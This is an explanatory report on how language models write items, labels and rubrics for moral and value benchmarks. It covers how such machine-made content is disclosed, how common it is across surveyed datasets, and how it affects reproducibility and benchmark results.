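# Machine-written items and labels in moral and value benchmarks: how common they are, how they are disclosed, and whether they can be reproduced

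## What a value evaluation's reference is, and where a model can enter it

A value evaluation tests how well a language model's answers match human values or moral judgments, or some stated moral standard. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, like the one behind ChatGPT. Researchers usually give the model a situation and compare its answer with an existing reference, such as a recorded judgment of that situation. Since 2022, language models have written many of the situations and some of the judgments.

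One invented record shows the parts.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Item | Dana promised to water her neighbour's plants and forgot. The plants died. The neighbour blames the heat, and Dana agrees with him. Was it wrong of Dana to agree? |
| Label | Wrong (four of the five people asked said so) |
| Tested model's answer | Not wrong |
| Score | 0 out of 1 |

The item is the text that the tested model receives. The label is the judgment that the dataset stores with it. The reference is whatever the scorer compares the model's answer with, which in Dana's case is the label. The benchmark's headline number is the share of matches over a thousand such records.

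The reference can also be the four-to-one split itself, rather than the single label "wrong". If 80% of people answered "wrong" and the tested model does so in half of its repeated runs, the model is off by 30 percentage points. For open-ended answers, the reference is often a rubric, a list of criteria such as "notes that the neighbour now believes something false". A few tests use no reference. For example, *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave five models 100 scenarios and checked only whether the models agreed with each other and with themselves.

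It also helps to check what the annotators were judging. For MoralChoice, a benchmark of two-option dilemmas, three annotators marked whether each action breaks a moral rule. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reused only the dilemmas where the annotators agreed that exactly one action broke the rule in question. Their agreement establishes which action breaks the rule, but not which action a person ought to take.

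### Where a model can enter

Items and labels are machine-made if a language model wrote, altered or assigned them, even if people checked the result. The generator is the model that did this work. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 datasets, records the source of the scenarios separately from the source of the labels, because the two often differ within one dataset.

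Most obviously, a model can write the item. Dana's story, for example, could come from prompting a model for a short dilemma about honesty between neighbours. The model may also write only part of the item. For the multilingual benchmark UniMoral, introduced in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025), a model supplied two possible actions for each new scenario and human annotators judged them. In the Artificial Moral Assistants benchmark, from *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), versions of GPT-4o wrote the scenarios, the actions, their consequences and the moral reasoning, and people then evaluated the reasoning.

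A model can also decide which candidate items to keep. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) had GPT-4o score each generated scenario on 20 quality questions and used the scores to help pick the 1,079 scenarios in the final set. The author graded a tenth of the dilemmas by hand and matched the model in over 92% of cases. Such a filter affects which items the benchmark includes, even though it writes no text and assigns no moral labels.

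A model can alter text that a person wrote. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) took posts with evenly split votes from Scruples, a collection of Reddit posts with human votes on who was in the wrong. GPT-4o then rewrote each post as a first-person narrative of about 200 words, and the paper kept the original votes. But people had voted on the original posts, and they might not split evenly on the condensed versions.

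The worry is justified because people are sensitive to small changes of wording. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared human and model ratings of moral scenarios before and after edits of a few words. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while models largely rated the two alike. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) follows the stricter practice. Of its 20 dilemmas with published human choice rates, 19 match the source text byte for byte. It rewrites the twentieth and therefore gives it no human reference value.

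Translation alters items more extensively, since every word changes. *Histoires Morales* (Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues, 2025) used gpt-3.5-turbo-16k to translate 12,000 human-written English stories into French. The prompt also asked for cultural adaptation, so John, who tips a dollar, becomes Jean, who tips a euro. Annotators checked samples of a hundred stories while the team refined the prompt. Four French annotators later judged a set of 500 norms and actions, and found 98% of the norms in line with French values. This is more checking than a plain translation gets, though Clausen and colleagues point out that people validated only a small part of the dataset.

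The fourth way a model can enter is by labelling the items, in which case the model rather than the five people supplies the word "wrong" for Dana. Researchers have done this for scenes from text-based games and for film scripts, where the volume of text makes human labelling expensive. A common compromise is to have people review the model's labels. The review's usefulness depends heavily on whether the reviewers saw the model's label before forming their own judgment.

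*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how seeing a model's suggestions changes human labels. It had 410 annotators tag quotes from community conversations with themes. When annotators worked alone, the labels chosen by the majority overlapped with GPT-4's suggestions only 40% of the time. When other annotators saw the suggestions first, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%. GPT-4's F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when it was scored against the assisted labels. The task was subjective but not moral, and the annotators were crowdworkers; experts might push back more. Even so, "human-checked" is a weak description of a label unless the paper also explains how the label was checked.

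### Rubrics, and the separate job of grading

A model can also write the rubric. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) finds that models now write most rubrics. It cites an experiment on 1,147 hard comparison pairs in which replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved judgment accuracy by 27% on average. The model-written rubrics tended to focus on surface features such as format and length. *RubricBench* (2026) gives an example from outside ethics in which the human rubric required the answer to state that the task was infeasible, while the model's rubric checked for specific software libraries.

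*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports results more favourable to models on moral dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics for cases from MoReBench, a benchmark for which professional philosophers had written the rubrics. On 100 cases, rubrics from three leading models captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of the content of the human rubrics. These figures should be read with caution because a model did the matching. The small Mistral 7B also reached 85.7%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the measure probably does not distinguish good rubrics from long lists.

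Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human rubrics broke MoReBench's own requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting those rubrics raised model scores by 18.4 points on average, even though the models' answers and the judge stayed the same.

Because answers can run to several paragraphs, *MoReBench* (2025) uses a language model to judge whether each one meets each criterion. This grading happens at test time, after the benchmark has been built, and doesn't change the items, labels or rubrics. Anyone who distrusts the judge can score the same answers again with a different one. A machine-made label can't be replaced this way, because it is the standard the answers have to match. A benchmark with human-written items and rubrics is therefore not machine-made merely because a model grades the answers.

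Writing the test items and judging the answers each distort results. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write test texts for translation, translate them, and judge the translations. They compared the rank each model gave itself, out of three, with the average rank its two rivals gave it. A model's own test favored it by 0.09 to 0.24 of a place when it only wrote the texts and an independent metric scored the translations, and by 0.26 to 0.55 when it also judged them. The study used languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, in which models write repetitively, so the effect may well be smaller for dilemmas in English.

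### Whose judgment the label records

Suppose a model wrote Dana's story and five people labelled it "wrong". The label still records what people thought, though a stilted story, or a generator that keeps producing the same dozen situations, would affect how far the result generalises.

If a person wrote the story and a model labelled it, the label records one model's output on one prompt. A tested model that scores 90% has agreed with the labelling model on nine stories out of ten. How often it agrees with people is unknown unless people label the stories too.

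Clausen and colleagues say that using model output to evaluate models is circular. They think it may be acceptable when a clearly defined moral principle determines the right answer, but they rule out model-written labels for comparisons with humans, which most of the studies in their survey aim to make.

A benchmark can show that its model labels closely track human ones by having people label a sample, provided the sample is a hard one. Agreement on familiar cases is poor evidence of agreement on new ones. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* reports that models mirrored human ratings on 30 scenarios that were close to their training data, or contained in it, but that the correlation dropped when the researchers changed the wording.

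### Evidence that origin changes a test

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) examined whether a model-written benchmark can replace a human-written one. It used two reading-comprehension benchmarks built by crowdworkers: CondaQA, which tests the implications of negated statements, and DROP, which tests counting and arithmetic over a passage. Using prompts refined over several rounds, the researchers had GPT-4-Turbo write new questions to the same specifications, along with small edits of the kind both benchmarks use to catch shallow reading.

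One author checked the generated questions and judged 72.8% of 114 CondaQA questions and 88.7% of 115 DROP questions valid. Sixteen language-processing researchers then compared generated and original material, and often preferred the generated version. They rated 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, against 58.1% of the human-written ones.

To test difficulty, Gill and colleagues used only questions that an author had found valid and on which at least two of three people gave the same answer. They tested five models on both versions. The figures are accuracy for CondaQA and F1 for DROP, in percent.

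| Tested model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The generated questions were easier, by a wide margin on DROP. Llama was a partial exception. It barely gained on CondaQA, and the share of questions it answered correctly across all edited versions of a passage fell from 51.2% on the human questions to 36.4% on the generated ones. The ranking of the models also changed, with GPT-4o last on the human CondaQA questions and first on the generated ones.

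The DROP gap may be overstated because the human-written sample was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on it but 83.1 on a larger sample of 1,000 original questions, about the same as on the generated set. CondaQA doesn't have this problem, but its generated set had only 59 unambiguous questions, so the exact order of the models means little. A rerun with a separate chat for each passage is more informative. The five models scored between 66.1% and 83.1% on the human-written questions, but between 79.7% and 83.1% on the generated ones. That second range is a difference of about two questions, so the generated set can hardly distinguish the models.

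The study included no moral items, and its notion of difficulty does not apply neatly to them, since many dilemmas have no correct answer. But moral items, too, could pass inspection, and even win a side-by-side comparison, and still produce different results.

There is some evidence of this for moral choices. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, added two options to each of 307 dilemmas, a compromise and a way of reframing the conflict. People wrote the extra options for 164 dilemmas and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Human participants chose an extra option about equally often in both groups, 60.4% of the time when people had written them and 62.2% when GPT-5 had. The average across 15 models was 41.0% for human-written options and 82.0% for GPT-5's. The two groups contained different dilemmas, so the comparison cannot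 prove that authorship caused the difference. GPT-5 favouring its own work does not fully explain it either, because open models from other developers showed a gap nearly as large.

### Four questions about any benchmark

How common machine-made content appears to be depends on which entry points one counts. A dataset with model-written dilemmas and human labels, for example, counts as having machine-made items but not machine-made labels.

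Disclosure is what authors tell readers in the paper or on the dataset card, the page that describes a dataset on its hosting site. Naming the product is often not enough to identify the version used. The Artificial Moral Assistants benchmark names "gpt-4o-2024-05-13", which is a snapshot, a fixed and dated version. Plain "gpt-4o" is an alias, which the provider can later point to a different version.

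Tracing requires not only disclosure but provenance, a record of where each item and label came from and what has happened to it since. A paper may state that a third of its items are model-written and still give no way to tell which ones. Reuse makes this worse, because a gap in one dataset's record can carry over to many later datasets. Clausen and colleagues trace most of the datasets in their survey back to three earlier ones.

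Machine-written content may be impossible to reproduce even when a paper names the exact model snapshot and prints every prompt, because the provider can withdraw the model, and then nobody outside the company can run it. An open-weight model avoids this problem because anyone can download its parameters under its licence. If the model is no longer available, the best substitute is the raw generations, meaning its output before anyone filtered or corrected it. These let a reader see what the authors discarded, although they don't make it possible to run the model again.

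## How moral and value benchmarks came to be written by models

Three datasets from 2020 and 2021, Social-Chem-101, Scruples and ETHICS, supplied much of the material for later moral benchmarks. People wrote nearly all of it. Some were Reddit users describing their own lives, and others were crowdworkers, paid to do small tasks online.

In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) set out to record the unspoken rules by which people judge everyday conduct. They collected one-sentence situations. About 60% were post titles from two Reddit forums, and the rest came from the Dear Abby advice column and a collection of crowdsourced short stories. For each situation, crowdworkers wrote one to five rules of thumb, phrased as if for a five-year-old, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Workers also rated the rules on 12 points, including how many people would agree and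 whether the action is legal. The dataset, Social-Chem-101, covers the norms of English speakers in North America.

In *SCRUPLES*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) argued that crowdsourced writing often contains accidental patterns that models learn instead of the task, and that published stories misrepresent the situations people actually meet. They therefore used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One poster had shut the door on a salesman before he could speak, and all seven voters blamed the salesman. Voters disagreed about many other posts, so the dataset keeps the full distribution of votes. Text-matching rules extracted the votes from the comments, with an average F1 of 0.92 against a hand check, so even these human labels contain some machine error.

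Lourie and colleagues also took actions from the post titles, paired them at random and asked crowdworkers which action in each pair was less ethical. One pair was shushing a toddler's family in a library and putting parsley on a roommate's eggs.

The ETHICS benchmark, from *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), covers justice, deontology (the ethics of duty), virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. Crowdworkers in North America and Britain wrote all the scenarios for the first four, and longer cases for the commonsense part came from Reddit. Clausen and colleagues object that anonymous crowdworkers are a strange choice for putting philosophical theories into practice. They also find that some examples look more like etiquette or personal preference than moral judgment.

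| Dataset | Text | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Social-Chem-101 | 104,000 one-sentence situations | 292,000 rules of thumb by crowdworkers |
| Scruples, anecdotes | 32,766 Reddit posts | 626,714 votes by Reddit commenters |
| Scruples, dilemmas | 10,000 pairs of actions from post titles | Five or ten crowdworkers per pair |
| ETHICS | Over 130,000 scenarios by crowdworkers and Reddit users | Crowdworkers and Reddit users |

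The figure for the size of ETHICS comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), which still uses the dataset. Others have extended ETHICS using the original method. Crowdworkers again wrote both the examples and the labels for *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart with the same five categories.

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* notes that newer models are approaching the maximum scores on existing moral benchmarks, and that some may have been trained on the test items. Both problems create demand for new items.

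### Models begin to write and label

Forbes and colleagues had already trained a model to write rules of thumb for situations it had not seen. The model wrote every rule in their paper's opening figure, although the dataset contains only rules written by crowdworkers.

By 2022, the datasets had begun to include machine-written text. According to Clausen and colleagues, a model answered questions for the Moral Integrity Corpus, and crowdworkers then wrote rules of thumb, using those in Social-Chem-101 as examples. For Contrastive Moral Stories, a model wrote variants that conflict with existing human-written stories.

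Eight benchmarks from 2023 to 2025, called the panel from here on, divide the work between people and models in different ways. In MoralChoice (2023), a model wrote whole dilemmas. The researchers gave it only instructions for clear-cut cases, but for ambiguous cases they also showed it dilemmas they had written themselves. Crowdworkers checked the model's dilemmas and supplied the labels.

In MACHIAVELLI (2023), by contrast, people wrote the text for fictional games where the player chooses what to do, and a model labelled the scenes for harmful or unethical behaviour. People did the labelling for Jiminy Cricket, an earlier benchmark built on text games. Clausen and colleagues point out that game scenarios can be unrealistic, and better labels wouldn't fix that.

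ValuePrism (2024) also starts from situations that people wrote, but its labels are lists of the values, rights and duties at stake in each situation rather than verdicts. A model wrote the lists, following examples that set the format, and crowdworkers validated them. It is easier for reviewers to reject an entry that doesn't belong than to notice that an important value is missing, because they have to think of the missing value themselves.

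DailyDilemmas (2025) consists of 1,360 model-written dilemmas on topics people ask each other for advice about, such as relationships and work. One is about whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked out of kindness. The benchmark tests which values a model prefers when two conflict. Other benchmarks, including MoReBench, have since used it as a source.

UniMoral (2025) mixes all these sources. Some of its scenarios are Reddit posts, and some come from academic studies of moral judgment. A model wrote others, using researchers' scenarios as examples. The annotators judged the actions and also answered a questionnaire about their own moral outlook, so researchers can check whether people with different outlooks judge the same case differently, which a single majority label would hide.

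### From dilemmas to actions and arguments

Two panel benchmarks of 2025 had models generate more than the dilemma, and they differ greatly in how much of the output people reviewed.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, built the Value-Informed Actions dataset to test whether the actions a model picks match its stated values. They combined 12 countries, 11 topics and 56 values from a standard psychological theory. For each combination, a model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, along with explanations, for a total of 14,784 actions. For example, a person expresses "social power" in a health setting by choosing the family's health care provider and making sure that everyone complies.

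The wording of the prompt greatly affected quality. Shen and colleagues tried eight prompts and had two AI experts judge 80 outputs from each. On average, the experts accepted 44% of the outputs from the worst prompt and 92% from the best. After another round of judging between the top two prompts, the team used the better one for the whole dataset.

People then reviewed 90 of the finished actions (0.6% of the total), ten from each of nine countries. Three reviewers from that country judged each action. Nobody reviewed actions from the other three of the 12 countries. By majority vote, the reviewers judged that 88% of the actions they saw correctly reflected the intended value and 80% were harmless.

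In the test, a model states whether it agrees with a value and chooses between the two actions. A mismatch counts as a gap between values and behaviour. GPT-4o-mini produced a mismatch in 15.5% of cases. The generator's error rate of around 12% could account for a fair part of that gap, though a faulty action won't always cause a mismatch and could even hide one.

The Artificial Moral Assistants benchmark is much smaller, and people judged practically all of the reasoning in it. Its builders prompted GPT-4o models with four published dilemmas as examples and kept 40 new scenarios that the models wrote. The models also took five values, such as loyalty and fairness, from each scenario and reasoned from each value to a specific rule of conduct, producing 200 derivations.

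For half of the scenarios, the model also listed possible actions and their consequences. It then wrote pairs of arguments, one claiming that the consequences satisfy a rule and the other that they violate it. Writing both sides ensured that the 1,090 arguments included plausible but mistaken ones as well as sound ones.

A pool of eight judges, all graduate students or above, scored the model's derivations and arguments. Their agreement was 0.68 on the derivations and 0.70 on the arguments, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In one scenario, Clara learns that her father's financial scam preys on elderly people. From the value of loyalty, the model derived the rule that loyalty should not come at the expense of justice. The judges gave this rule the lowest mark, presumably because it is more about justice than about loyalty. They also flagged 87 arguments as defective, mostly because the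 model had argued for the wrong side.

In one part of the benchmark, tested models score the same reasoning, and the benchmark compares their scores with the judges'. In the other part, they write new reasoning, and a small model trained on the judges' scores grades it as good or not. That grader was right on 75% of held-out cases, so the results from the first part are more firmly based on human judgment.

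### A 2026 benchmark with ten thousand dilemmas

In *D2VBench*, Hao, Cao and colleagues (2026) considered everyday dilemmas like those in DailyDilemmas too simple because they usually set just one value against another. Their Chinese-language replacement has 10,000 dilemmas in which several values conflict, each with four possible actions.

People first defined 158 value concepts. For each concept, a model generated as many basic scenarios as it could and listed the people who might be involved. It then turned each scenario into a first-person dilemma for one of those people. Software removed near-duplicates after both steps. Two annotators checked every dilemma, and an expert settled disagreements. Next, a model wrote the four actions for each dilemma, with instructions to include passive or immoral ones. Two annotators checked whether the actions were reasonable and fitted the dilemma.

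People then started rewriting the machine-written dilemmas. In one, a pesticide dealer in North China wants to switch to biological pest control, but farmers find it slow and expensive. An annotator added a government ban that takes effect in three months, a father who calls the switch a betrayal of the family, and competitors who threaten a boycott. The final text combines machine writing with substantial human additions.

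People also produced the reference. For each action, two annotators listed points that a good answer choosing that action should cover, such as risks and practical obstacles, and an expert finalised the list. Annotators also marked the action that best fits "universal values", which gets 1.5 times the weight of the others in the scoring formula.

The lists in D2VBench average about 13 points per action and contain over half a million points in total, more than 20 times the number of criteria MoReBench got from 53 experts. Anyone relying on D2VBench would want to know how long the annotators spent on each point.

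### Why builders turned to models

Cost is the obvious reason to use models instead of people. Hao and colleagues paid people 8 yuan, roughly a dollar, for each model response they graded in a check of the scoring system. For *MoReBench*, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b graded a trial set of 300 responses for $1.91, less than a cent each. It agreed with the experts almost as well as GPT-5, which cost $156.12. These prices are for grading, not for writing dilemmas, and the two tasks differed in language and rubric, but a more than hundredfold difference in price matters when a benchmark needs thousands of labels.

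Human review can also be fairly quick if the dataset is small. Based on the time estimates in the Artificial Moral Assistants instructions, one person could judge all 1,290 passages of reasoning in about 12 hours. Writing them by hand would have taken far longer.

The builders themselves write more about coverage. A grid like the one in Value-Informed Actions needs text for every cell, and forums are unlikely to supply it for a cell such as a leisure activity in Uganda that goes against the value of detachment from worldly concerns. Hao and colleagues also wanted to reach parts of daily life that existing benchmarks had neglected.

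However, a benchmark can cover all its intended topics and still cover them unevenly. D2VBench has 1,235 dilemmas about human rights and only 188 about health. As many scenarios as possible were requested for each concept, and the number kept varied widely between categories.

Models also let researchers control the wording of items, which they can't do when they collect posts from Reddit. OffTheRails (2023) used templates of causes and effects to add context systematically, so that scenarios differ in known ways. MoralChoice could specify whether a dilemma should be clear or ambiguous, and the Artificial Moral Assistants benchmark could request a bad argument to match each good one.

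Clausen and colleagues also mention privacy. An invented dilemma need not expose a real poster, although a model can repeat private text from its training data. They warn that generated scenarios may have patterns of style and content that natural text lacks. Lourie and colleagues made much the same complaint about crowdworkers in 2021. Replacing paid writers with models saved money but did not obviously solve the problem.

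### The return to human references

Two benchmarks from 2025 kept machine-written text but went back to having people set the standard that answers must meet. MoReBench, the last benchmark in the panel, recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, almost two thirds of whom had doctorates. These experts wrote 23,018 criteria for judging the reasoning in 1,000 scenarios.

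Each rubric has at least 20 criteria. The expert gave each criterion a weight from −3, for something that would badly damage an answer, to +3, for something essential. A second expert reviewed the rubric and could add or change criteria, and then the research team reviewed it. The rubrics assess how a model reasons, because many of the dilemmas allow more than one defensible decision.

The team tested whether the rubrics favoured a particular conclusion by having two groups of experts write high-quality arguments for opposite decisions in 30 cases. The two groups' arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, which was not a significant difference. This is good evidence that the rubrics don't favour one conclusion over another, but Zhu and Lazar found many other faults when they later rewrote them.

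The scenarios about advising people come from DailyDilemmas, and those about AI systems acting on their own come from a related collection, AIRiskDilemmas. The builders also generated longer versions with extra complications. Another group is called "Expert Written", which is misleading. People collected the underlying cases from ethics literature, debate competitions and news about applied ethics, but the builders then used prompts to generate the scenarios that tested models receive.

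*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic concern about labels. Most value datasets record which value an annotator sees in a text. An annotator may think a sentence sounds traditional, for example, while people who care about tradition feel no connection to it. Han and colleagues asked people how close sample texts from two existing datasets were to their own thoughts, then compared the answers with the participants' values.

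Only 5% of the items from ValueNet, which people had labelled, matched their original labels, as did 10% of those from FULCRA, which a model had labelled. Human labelling therefore did not prevent the mismatch.

Value Portrait starts from 104 real questions. Some come from conversations with chatbots, and the others come from Scruples and Dear Abby, sources the field had already used in 2020. GPT-4o-mini filtered the questions before the researchers chose the final set, and GPT-4o wrote five responses to each. Han and colleagues had first tried to have GPT-4o write responses that expressed a particular value, but only 11.25% of these matched the intended value, so they asked it for varied perspectives instead.

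The labels then came from 681 people. About 46 of them rated each of the 520 responses on a six-point scale for how similar it was to their own thoughts. The participants also filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. If people who care more about security tend to identify more with a response, with a correlation of at least 0.3, the response counts as a measure of security. Nobody has to decide which value the text expresses, which makes the labels harder for a generator to distort.

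The correlations between responses and values are noisy. With 46 raters, a correlation of 0.3 only just passes the usual 5% test of statistical significance. Han and colleagues compared 520 responses with ten values, and 549 of the 5,200 pairs passed. About 200 would have passed by chance if the responses were unrelated to the values. Most of the 549 links are therefore probably real, but any single item is weak evidence about the value it is supposed to measure.

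## How much of the published record is machine-made

All eight panel benchmarks contain machine-made content, so they can't be used to estimate how common it is. The closest thing to a direct audit is the survey by Clausen and colleagues, who sorted 45 moral-judgment datasets by who or what supplied the scenarios and labels. They don't give a total for machine-made content, but one of their figures lists every dataset that has some. Counting each name once gives 24 of the 45, or 53%.

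In 16 of the 24, a model generated complete examples. In five of those 16, including the Moral Integrity Corpus, the examples were replies to questions rather than moral situations. A dataset for judging what chatbots say needs machine-written replies, so using a model there is not just a way to save effort.

In six datasets, a model altered existing text. GenMO changes the gender of the people involved, NormBank adds features such as social roles, and the Moral Bias Probe varies only the syntax and punctuation. In three datasets, a model labelled scenarios that came from elsewhere. These groups add up to 25 because the Moral Turing Test belongs to two of them. If altered text is not counted as machine-made, the total is 19 datasets, or 42%.

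### The count by year

The table sorts the 45 datasets by year of publication. The last two columns overlap, because a model can supply both the items and the labels of one dataset.

| Year | Datasets | Any machine-made content | Machine-made items | Machine-made labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2023 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 2024 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 5 |
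| 2025 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 45 | 24 | 21 | 9 |

The share with any machine-made content climbs from nothing to 85% in 2024, then falls to 45% in 2025. The fall is poor evidence that builders are going back to human writers. Five of the six 2025 datasets without machine-made content reuse material that people had produced earlier:

- Global-MMLU translates an older multiple-choice test.
- DFAR builds on ETHICS.
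- IndieValueCatalog draws on the World Values Survey, a long-running international questionnaire.
- MoralBench combines a psychology questionnaire with vignettes, the short test stories that psychologists use.
- A dataset by Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen also takes its vignettes from earlier research.

The sixth is BiGGen Bench. Clausen and colleagues could trace a few of its scenarios to an earlier set of dilemmas, but not the rest.

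The two 2024 datasets without machine-made content also reuse older human material. MMMLU is a human translation of the same test as Global-MMLU, and WorldValuesBench uses the World Values Survey. The number of datasets that only reuse such material therefore rose from two in 2024 to at least five in 2025, which accounts for most of the apparent decline.

Even Global-MMLU may not count as human-made. Clausen and colleagues describe 14 of its languages as human-translated, including ten taken directly from MMMLU, which suggests that software translated the rest of the benchmark's languages. They count *Histoires Morales* as machine-made because a language model translated it. Whether Global-MMLU should also count as machine-made depends on whether its translation software was a language model.

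The survey also omits four machine-written datasets from 2025 that are in the panel: DailyDilemmas, Value-Informed Actions, the Artificial Moral Assistants benchmark and *MoReBench*. At least one of these omissions may be deliberate, since the survey excludes general work on value alignment that doesn't explicitly concern moral values. Adding all four would bring the 2025 count to 9 of 15, or 60%, so the 2025 figure depends heavily on which datasets are included. The 60% isn't a better estimate, because the panel consists of benchmarks that models helped to make.

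The gap between 2024 and 2025 could also be due to chance, because there are so few datasets. If practice had not changed, a gap this wide would still occur about one time in twelve.

People still write new moral datasets, such as the crowdsourced JETHICS, which came out in 2025 and is also missing from the survey. By contrast, the dilemmas that Hao and colleagues published in 2026 began as model output. These two cases provide little evidence about the overall rate.

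Repeated entries affect the total too. Two 2023 papers, one by Rao and colleagues and one by Tanmay and colleagues, used the same set of vignettes, and the survey lists them as two human-written datasets. MMLU, MMMLU and Global-MMLU ask largely the same moral questions in different languages. Counting each of these groups once would give 24 of 42, or 57%. The machine-made datasets probably overlap as well, so a full correction could raise or lower the share.

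### Items and labels counted separately

In the survey's main table, 21 of the 45 datasets (47%) have machine-made items and nine (20%) have machine-made labels. Six have both, so 24 (53%) have at least one. For anyone relying on a benchmark's scores, the number of datasets with machine-made labels matters more than the 53%.

Counting only the datasets in the "Labeling" branch of the survey's figure understates how many have machine-made labels. That branch lists just three, MACHIAVELLI, CharMoral and the Moral Turing Test, in which a model labelled scenarios it had not written. Clausen and colleagues file the other six under example generation because the model produced the labels along with the scenarios.

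Most of the nine also have human labels, or at least human involvement in the labelling. Only three datasets, 7% of the survey, have no human source of labels in the table:

| Dataset | Where the scenarios came from | Human source of labels |
|---|---|---|
| MACHIAVELLI | Text-based games | None listed |
| CharMoral | Film scripts | None listed |
| MSQAD | Human Rights Watch articles and a model | None listed |
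| ValuePrism | Laypeople and a model | Laypeople |
| Flames | Laypeople and a model | Laypeople |
| δ-Rules-of-Thumb | Laypeople and a model | Laypeople |
| Moral Beliefs | A model | Laypeople |
| Moral Turing Test | Researchers' vignettes | Laypeople |
| CMoralEval | Television, newspapers, academic papers and a model | Laypeople and scholars |

A human source in this table can mean different things. For Moral Beliefs, people judged machine-written scenarios themselves, while for ValuePrism, crowdworkers validated lists a model had already written. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment showed that people who see a model's suggestions first tend to agree with them, so the validated labels deserve less trust than the ones people produced themselves.

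Scenarios also tend to come from both people and models. Of the 21 datasets with machine-made items, 19 also have a human source of scenarios, and only OffTheRails and Moral Beliefs depend entirely on a model. But the human contribution can be small. MoralChoice counts as mixed because the researchers wrote some dilemmas by hand, partly as examples for the model.

Some of the coding is debatable. ValuePrism's scenarios are listed in the table as machine-made, although the dataset started from situations that people wrote. Without it, the count of datasets with machine-made items would be 20. According to the figure, a model adjusted the language style in the Moral Turing Test, but the table lists the model only as a source of labels. If the restyled text was part of the items, that dataset would count as having both machine-made items and machine-made labels. Neither change would affect the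 totals much.

Machine-made labels are more common in recent datasets. They appear in seven of the 24 datasets from 2024 and 2025 (29%), but in only two of the 21 earlier ones (10%).

### Closed models

Sixteen of the 24 datasets rely on closed models, which outsiders can use only on the provider's terms. Clausen and colleagues name eight exceptions: both datasets from 2022, two of the six from 2023, three of the 11 from 2024 and one of the five from 2025. Dataset builders seem to have moved towards closed models as they used models more, though the numbers are small.

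The pattern is stronger for labels. Of the nine datasets with machine-made labels, all but δ-Rules-of-Thumb got at least some of them from a model that only its owner can inspect or keep a copy of.

### Benchmarks of all kinds

The use of machine-written items in moral datasets might be part of a general trend. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. The papers introduced benchmarks for language models, on topics from medicine to computer code. A language model generated at least some of the test items in 31.2% of the papers.

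Fewer benchmarks took items from models than from their own authors, who wrote items by hand in 43.3% of cases, or from existing benchmarks, which supplied items in 42.6%. Only a third of the benchmarks had a single source. As with the moral datasets, a benchmark that "uses model-generated items" usually contains items from other sources too.

In the same paper's recommendations, Bean and colleagues write that 47.5% of the benchmarks generate synthetic examples to increase their size. They don't explain how this fits with the 31.2% figure.

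The two published figures probably differ because "synthetic" covers more than the output of language models. The reviewers' coding sheet, available on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, has one category for items generated by a language model and another for items generated procedurally, such as by filling in a template. RobustLR, a test of deductive reasoning, consists of template-made logic problems and falls only in the second category. Among the first 40 benchmarks in the sheet, nine have model-generated items and another seven have only procedural ones. Those seven make up 17.5% of the 40, close to the gap of 16.3 percentage points between the published figures. The first 40 rows aren't a random sample, so this supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

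The higher figure could also be a mistake. Another figure in the same recommendations, 38.2% for benchmarks that reuse data from earlier benchmarks or human exams, can't be right if 42.6% reuse earlier benchmarks alone, according to the results section. For the use of language models, 31.2% is the figure to quote.

It is still a rough figure. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers. Their agreement averaged 0.524 over 30 questions, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement about the source of the items was slightly higher, at 0.561, but the test was lenient. Reviewers could tick several sources, and they counted as agreeing if more than 30% of the sources ticked by either reviewer were ticked by both.

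If one reviewer ticks "author-crafted" and "LLM-generated", and the other ticks "author-crafted" and "another benchmark", they count as agreeing because both ticked "author-crafted", even though they disagree about whether a model wrote anything. The agreement score is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the 31.2% is.

The review also covers conference proceedings only up to 2024, and many of those papers describe benchmarks built a year or so earlier. It leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

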